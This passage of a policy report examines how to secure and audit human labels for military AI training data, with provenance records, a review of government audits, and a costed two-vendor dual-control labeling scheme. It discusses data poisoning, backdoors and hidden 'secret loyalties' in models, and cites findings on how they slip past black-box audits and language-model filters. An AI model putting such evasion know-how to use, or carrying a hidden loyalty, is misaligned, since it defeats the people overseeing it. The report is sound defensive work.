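These results don't show that tracing would find a careful saboteur. Min's team flipped between 4 and 7 percent of the labels, at least 16 times the share in the example of 250 in 100,000. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that researchers usually test such methods on planted errors because nobody knows which items in a real dataset caused the behavior.

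The auditor also has to describe the unwanted behavior correctly. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), some training examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that didn't match. The best way to describe the behavior depended on which kind of error the researchers were looking for. An auditor who traces a model's wrong answers back to its training data might therefore miss the examples that taught it to give bad explanations.

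Gradient-based tracing also requires the training data and the model's weights. The Pentagon could demand both for a detector it commissions. For the commercial models on GenAI.mil, it would probably have to ask the developers to do the tracing.

### What the records must show

Tracing leads an auditor only as far as a training item. To link that item to a person or a rule, the auditor needs provenance records, which show where each label came from and what happened to it afterward.

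| Record | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| The labeler's verified identity and employer | Find everything else that person labeled |
| The version of the labeling instructions in force | Tell a labeler's mistake from a bad rule |
| The original label and every change, with the name of whoever made it | See whether a reviewer or quality lead replaced a correct label |
| Any software that suggested the label, and its version | Find other labels the same software influenced |

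Suppose 1,000 pickups in the valley are labeled "military". If the dataset holds only the final labels, an auditor will suspect the labelers. A full record might show that the labelers had marked nearly all of the pickups as civilian and that the quality lead changed those labels in one afternoon.

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommended records of this kind in *AI Data Security* (2025). The guidance advises organizations to log changes to their data in an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't alter or remove them. Whoever revises the data, including data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, should sign the revision digitally. Customers can use cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the data changes, to confirm that nobody has altered a delivery in transit. If the database fails its security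 check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

The guidance also calls for using software to look for anomalies before training and auditing training data regularly, though it lists the audits as a remedy for statistical bias. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encouraged defense contractors and owners of national security systems to review it.

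Most of these measures protect data against changes after someone has labeled it. The guidance tells organizations to guard data against insiders "from the moment data is ingested", but labelers have already done their work by then. A valid signature doesn't show that a label is correct, though it makes the signer's other labels much easier to find later. Such a ledger is more likely to expose a quality lead who changes labels, because it would record every change under the lead's name.

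Some of the other advice is weaker. The agencies want vendors to certify that their data is free of *known* compromised material, but a vendor that never looked for any could truthfully sign this. They also recommend adding good data until it outnumbers the bad, but judging by the experiments of Souly's team, this does little against backdoors. The agencies describe filtering bad data from the largest models as "a best-effort endeavor".

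### What the government has audited

The main public review of Project Maven is the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). It examined whether officials had followed federal procurement rules in monitoring three contracts with ECS, one with MORSE Corporation and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University.

The Inspector General's findings on Maven were mostly positive. Officials met the contractors every week, reviewed the finances in detail and regularly inspected how well the algorithms performed. But the Maven team hadn't written down its procedures or the measures it used, so the knowledge could be lost when staff left or another agency took over. The Inspector General recommended that Maven's chief document the procedures, and closed this recommendation after the team supplied a standard operating procedure and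 an acquisition guide. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider using Maven's methods elsewhere, was still open when the report came out in January 2022.

**The evaluation almost certainly didn't check any labels.** The Inspector General's staff interviewed officials remotely because of the pandemic and reviewed work statements, quality plans, progress reports and invoices. They reported using no computer-processed data, and their list of documents includes no datasets or labeling instructions. Parts of the report are redacted, so it may mention labeling, but checking the labels themselves would have required different evidence.

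Other reviews have come close to the subject:

- The Inspector General evaluated Maven in November 2019, but that report is classified. It may have covered labels.
- A June 2020 audit found that four parts of the Pentagon and two contractors didn't consistently protect their AI data from internal and external threats. As the Inspector General later summarized it, this concerned security controls. It didn't concern whether the labels were right.
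- The Inspector General's November 2024 evaluation of CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, was originally supposed to cover how that office buys and develops AI. The evaluators narrowed it to strategy and policy after finding that important documents were overdue, and said they would consider examining the rest later.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. GAO mentioned concerns about training on flawed data, but its questions were about how agencies buy AI and share what they learn.

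GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, and GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and four had not identified any operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten positions. GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department, but the findings suggest that few people are available to look at training data.

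No public government audit appears to have checked the labels in a military training dataset. NGA or its contractors may well do so privately, and Enabled Intelligence presumably measures its 95 percent accuracy in some way. A basic public audit would take much less time than the Inspector General's year-long Maven evaluation. An imagery analyst who spent two minutes on each label could check 1,000 of them in about 33 hours.

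## Can redundant labeling and audits work as dual control?

Ordinary redundant labeling would fail the US military's rules for dual control, and so would an audit after training. A stricter arrangement could come close to meeting them, but it would take about three times the work of labeling everything once. The extra work makes sense for a small dataset that determines what a military model refuses, but not for most training data.

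### What dual control requires

The most detailed public rules on dual control are for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) adds conditions on who those two people can be.

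Other rules apply the idea more widely. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* covers nuclear explosives and any "other crucial asset" the department specifies. *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text, covers the secret keys for encrypted communications, which stay in containers with two combination locks, and nobody may have both combinations. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards, applies the idea to computer commands.

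Taken together, these rules suggest five conditions:

1. Two authorized people take part. The Air Force requires both to have passed a reliability program and safety training, and to have an assignment to the task.
2. Each can recognize a wrong act. The Air Force adds that they must be able to do so "promptly".
3. Neither can finish alone. Under NIST's control, a protected command doesn't run until two people have approved it.
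4. Each is independent of the other.
5. Either can stop the work. Members of an Air Force team must take "immediate, positive steps" to prevent or stop an unauthorized act.

Independence is the least explicit of the five. The Air Force doesn't let two people with only interim certification form a team, or let guards who control entry to a restricted area team up with someone inside it. NIST wants the staff who manage access to a system kept separate from those who manage its audit records. But two airmen who share a commander, a training course and a manual can still form a team. That is probably good enough for a weapon, because the manual sets out each step and anyone who knows the manual can spot a wrong step. Labeling needs more independence than the nuclear rules require, because labelers make judgments and two people with the same training can both sincerely choose the wrong answer.

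### Three raters and a majority vote

Suppose one vendor has three raters judge each pair of chatbot answers and keeps the majority's choice. This meets the first condition only if the vendor checks identities, because someone with two accounts can supply two of the three votes.

It fails the second if the raters don't know what the model is for. A rater who imagines a civilian user may be excellent at spotting false or rude answers but may not realize that an answer helps an officer bypass the people who approve targets.

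No rater can overrule the other two, so the vote meets the third condition. But a quality lead who can overwrite the result can decide any label alone. The Air Force would probably count this as a violation even if the lead never changed a label, since its units must report any case in which a lone person had the opportunity to tamper. An agency that adopted this standard would check who has permission to edit the labels before it checked the labels.

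The raters also share an employer and a set of instructions, so they aren't independent. None of them can stop the work. If one rater sees that an answer is dangerous and the other two don't, the software records the dangerous answer as the better one. On an Air Force team, the person who noticed would have a duty to intervene. Requiring unanimity would let a single rater stop the work, as long as the vendor didn't remove the raters who object most often.

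### An audit as the second person

The Air Force treats detecting tampering as a separate job from preventing it. It puts seals on certain switches, covers and components. A broken seal shows that someone may have been inside, but a seal can't keep anyone out. An audit after training has the same weakness. It may reveal that someone corrupted the data, but by then the model has learned from that data and analysts may be relying on the model.

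When an Air Force unit finds a broken seal, it must keep control of the system until it has resolved the matter. An audit can similarly prevent harm if training can't begin until the auditor signs off.

Even then, the auditor acts as a second person only for the labels in the sample. An audit before training therefore works as dual control over the delivery as a whole, but dual control over each label requires a second labeler.

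### What comes close today

No publicly described labeling project appears to meet all five conditions, though some meet one or more. In xView, a batch passed only if it matched the experts' own labels on a few squares, so the audit came before release. NVIDIA used two vendors for one of its preference datasets, but gave them different material. Sending both vendors some of the same comparisons would have let two separately employed groups check each other.

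Defense contractors may also face a dual-control rule for computer systems. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* quotes a requirement to use dual authorization for "critical or sensitive system and organizational operations" affecting controlled unclassified information. The requirement belongs to a set that *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) revised in May. The set is meant for high-value assets and critical programs, and when the revision came out, the Pentagon had not yet added it to its CMMC certification program, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026). An agency could decide that changing a labeling rule is a sensitive operation, but nothing suggests that any agency has.

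The nearest proposal from AI security addresses secret loyalties, which are a model's hidden tendencies to serve an attacker's interests. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that corrupting instruction or preference data mostly requires inside access, and that developers probably vet this data less carefully than text from the public internet. They want auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. They also propose government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models. Such an exercise would be a good test of double labeling because the organizers would know exactly which labels were bad.

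### A scheme for 100,000 refusal preferences

Suppose the Pentagon commissions 100,000 comparisons to teach a military assistant when to refuse. Each consists of a request an officer might make and two possible answers. The following scheme would come close to meeting the five conditions:

1. Two vendors with no common owner each assign one rater to every comparison. Software chooses the raters at random, and neither rater sees the other's choice. Both know that the model is for the military and have training in its rules on refusals.
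2. If the two raters agree, their choice stands. If they disagree, a government adjudicator decides without knowing which vendor chose which answer. A second adjudicator independently judges one in ten of these disputes.
3. The government writes 2,000 gold items, mixes them into the work and keeps the list to itself.
4. Every change to the instructions needs a second signature from a government expert, who first tries the new wording on borderline cases. This includes replies to raters' questions that settle how to apply a rule.
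5. No rater may judge more than 4 percent of the comparisons in any category, such as requests to leave out a doubt.
6. Training can't begin until an auditor who had no part in the labeling has signed for the exact version of the data.

The adjudicator is the person most likely to become an unreviewed insider. But when there are only two possible answers, the adjudicator always agrees with one of the raters, so two people have chosen every final label. A dishonest adjudicator could influence a label only when the raters disagree.

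On contested subjects, an adjudicator can decide a larger share of the labels than a single rater does. If 2,000 comparisons concern reporting doubts and the raters split on half of them, ten adjudicators would decide about 100 each. That is 5 percent of the category, compared with about 2 percent for a rater at a vendor with 50 raters. Adjudicators should therefore also have a cap on how much of a category they decide, and the second adjudicator should recheck more disputes in the most sensitive categories.

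People who know which items are gold shouldn't rate or adjudicate. A Department of Defense directive requires a similar separation for nuclear weapons. It bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 information, which concerns ways to defeat a weapon's safeguards, from two-person teams that could get access to a weapon.

The second signature on instructions also has a nuclear parallel. The Department of Defense requires an independent analysis before it certifies a nuclear weapon system, and a new certification after any significant change to procedures, equipment, software or facilities. Labeling rules should likewise require independent analysis before approval and a new approval after any significant change.

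**Redundant labeling can't reliably catch sabotage on a question the Pentagon hasn't answered.** If honest raters are evenly divided on whether a report should include a doubt, the second rater will agree with a saboteur half the time, and the label will pass. The Pentagon has to decide beforehand what the model should do and write it into the instructions, so that raters can recognize a wrong choice as an airman under dual control can recognize a wrong step.

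The scheme must also cover the people or software that write the answers, because two raters can honestly prefer an answer without noticing a hidden cue in it. If the project includes example answers for the model to imitate, a second person should approve each one, since these examples may affect the model more than the rankings do.

### What it would cost

The estimate below assumes that a rater takes three minutes per comparison and a government expert ten. It also assumes that the two raters disagree 27 percent of the time, as InstructGPT's labelers did.

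| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two ratings of each of the 100,000 comparisons | 10,000 |
| Two ratings of each of the 2,000 gold items | 200 |
| Writing the gold items, with two experts on each | 670 |
| Adjudicating 27,000 disagreements | 4,500 |
| Second adjudication of one dispute in ten | 450 |
| Testing 50 changes to the instructions, at four hours each | 200 |
| Auditing 3,000 labels before training | 500 |
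| Total | 16,520 |

Labeling everything once would take 5,000 hours. If a rater costs $60 an hour and a government expert $120, single labeling would cost $300,000 and the scheme about $1.37 million. The difference is about 1 percent of the Army's $99 million contract with Scale AI.

Experts would be harder to find than money. With 50 raters at each vendor, the ratings would take less than three weeks of full-time work. Ten adjudicators would then need about twelve weeks to settle the disputes, though they could start before the rating was finished.

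Clearer instructions would save the most time. If they reduced disagreement to 10 percent, the adjudicators' work would fall from 4,950 hours to about 1,830. But a bad rule can also raise agreement, so the agency should be wary of a sudden rise after someone changes the instructions.

### Which data deserves it

The full scheme is practical only for small, important datasets. Applying it to a million comparisons would take almost 50,000 hours of adjudication, or about 27 adjudicators working for a year.

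The top tier should include data on what a model refuses, whom it defers to and when it flags uncertainty. For imagery, it should include labels that distinguish military from civilian objects, and the test images for those classes. If a label takes 30 seconds, adding a second label to all 50,000 pickups in a delivery of a million objects would take about 420 hours, compared with about 8,300 hours for every object.

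A middle tier, such as boxes around buildings or document summaries, could have one label for most items, two for some, and an audit before training. Data on tone or formatting probably needs only the vendor's normal checks. The government should still check a sample from the lower tiers, because someone could put a corrupted item there to avoid the stricter checks.

The labeling instructions belong in the top tier whatever the data is, since a second signature costs so little.

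### Emergencies and classified data

A scheme that takes three months is too slow for urgent work, such as labeling a new type of drone. For nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force lets people depart from the two-person rule if an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but it doesn't count war-plan exercises as emergencies. NIST tells organizations to weigh the risk of requiring dual authorization where public safety requires an immediate response, and it describes overrides that leave an audit record.

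For the new drone, an agency could train a detector on labels from one group, mark those labels as provisional, and have the second group check them within a week. If the second group found a problem, the agency could remove the labels and retrain the detector. The agency might start treating every project as urgent, so a named official should have to approve each exception, and the provisional labels should expire if nobody checks them.

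If the comparisons contain classified material, both vendors need cleared raters, and there may not be enough of them for two separate groups. On a contract like Sequoia, a partner that the main contractor pays wouldn't be fully independent. Government analysts would be a better choice for a small, important set of comparisons.

The agency could also replace the classified details with invented ones so that a second, uncleared group could judge the requests. This should work for a question about whether to obey an unlawful order, but less well for a request whose right answer depends on a secret source. The Air Force's rule on interim certification offers a compromise for people still waiting for a full clearance. They could rate if the security rules allowed it, but never paired with another newcomer.

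### Collusion and coercion

Two-person control has failed when criminals coerced both people. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) describes the 1983 robbery of a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards had the keys and combinations to the vault. An employee identified the guards to the robbers, who poured liquid accelerant over them until they cooperated. The robbers took £26 million in gold and diamonds. In Belfast in 2004, robbers held relatives of two Northern Bank officials hostage and forced the officials, who both had keys to the vault, to help steal £26.5 million.

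The robbers knew whom to threaten, but blind random assignment would make it difficult to know which raters to target. Nobody could tell in advance which two people would judge a particular comparison, and the two would never learn each other's names. If 5 percent of the raters at each vendor were colluding, random assignment would still pair them with each other on about 250 of the 100,000 comparisons. That isn't negligible, since Souly's team planted one type of backdoor with about 250 documents. But the colluding raters couldn't write the requests or choose which ones they saw.

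Adjudicators, auditors and the people who sign off on changes to the labeling instructions are few and easy to identify, so they are more exposed to bribes and threats. NIST suggests rotating dual-authorization duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation would help here too, as would choosing the second signer from a pool at the last moment.

Someone senior could also bypass the scheme. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives at AI companies often have the authority to override security controls and can present unusual access as a business need. If a commercial developer runs the training, an executive could have staff leave out the approved data or add other data after the audit. The Pentagon could make the developer keep signed records of each training run, but it would have to trust those records unless its own people controlled the computers.

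### When approval becomes routine

A second signature adds little protection if the signer never refuses or, like many of Microsoft's digital escorts, can't judge the work. A government expert who has approved 49 sensible changes to the labeling instructions may well sign the fiftieth without reading it.

Blind double labeling is less vulnerable to this because the second rater has to choose a label without seeing the first. Careless choices produce disagreements that the adjudicators notice. This is a good reason to spend money on a second independent label instead of on a reviewer who sees the first.

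The agency could occasionally submit a deliberately bad change to the instructions to test whether the second signer catches it. A third person would make sure the change never reaches the raters. If signers miss several of these changes, their other signatures offer little assurance.

### Would testing the finished model be better value?

For $200,000, less than a fifth of the scheme's extra cost, the agency could pay experts the same hourly rate to spend ten minutes on each of 10,000 answers from the finished model. This review would also test the effects of the developer's civilian training data, which no new labeling scheme can cover.

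Testing works well for broad changes. Banerjee and Aarne consider a consistent political bias fairly easy to find, because evaluators can keep asking about sensitive topics. Backdoors are harder to find this way.

Checking the training data can reveal what testing the model misses. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to favor a particular actor. Audits that could only question the finished model could miss the loyalty, while monitoring the training data identified corrupted examples even when they were a small share of it, between 3 and 12.5 percent. However, those shares are at least 12 times the 0.25 percent (250 in 100,000) in the collusion example.

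Data checks can also fail. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose corrupted examples a language model failed to filter out even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. Human raters might miss such examples too.

An agency that can't afford both a second group of raters and tests of the model should probably choose the tests. But testers can find only the problems they think to ask about, and a model's refusals matter most in situations that nobody foresaw. For a model that will help choose targets, $1 million for a second group of raters seems reasonable.
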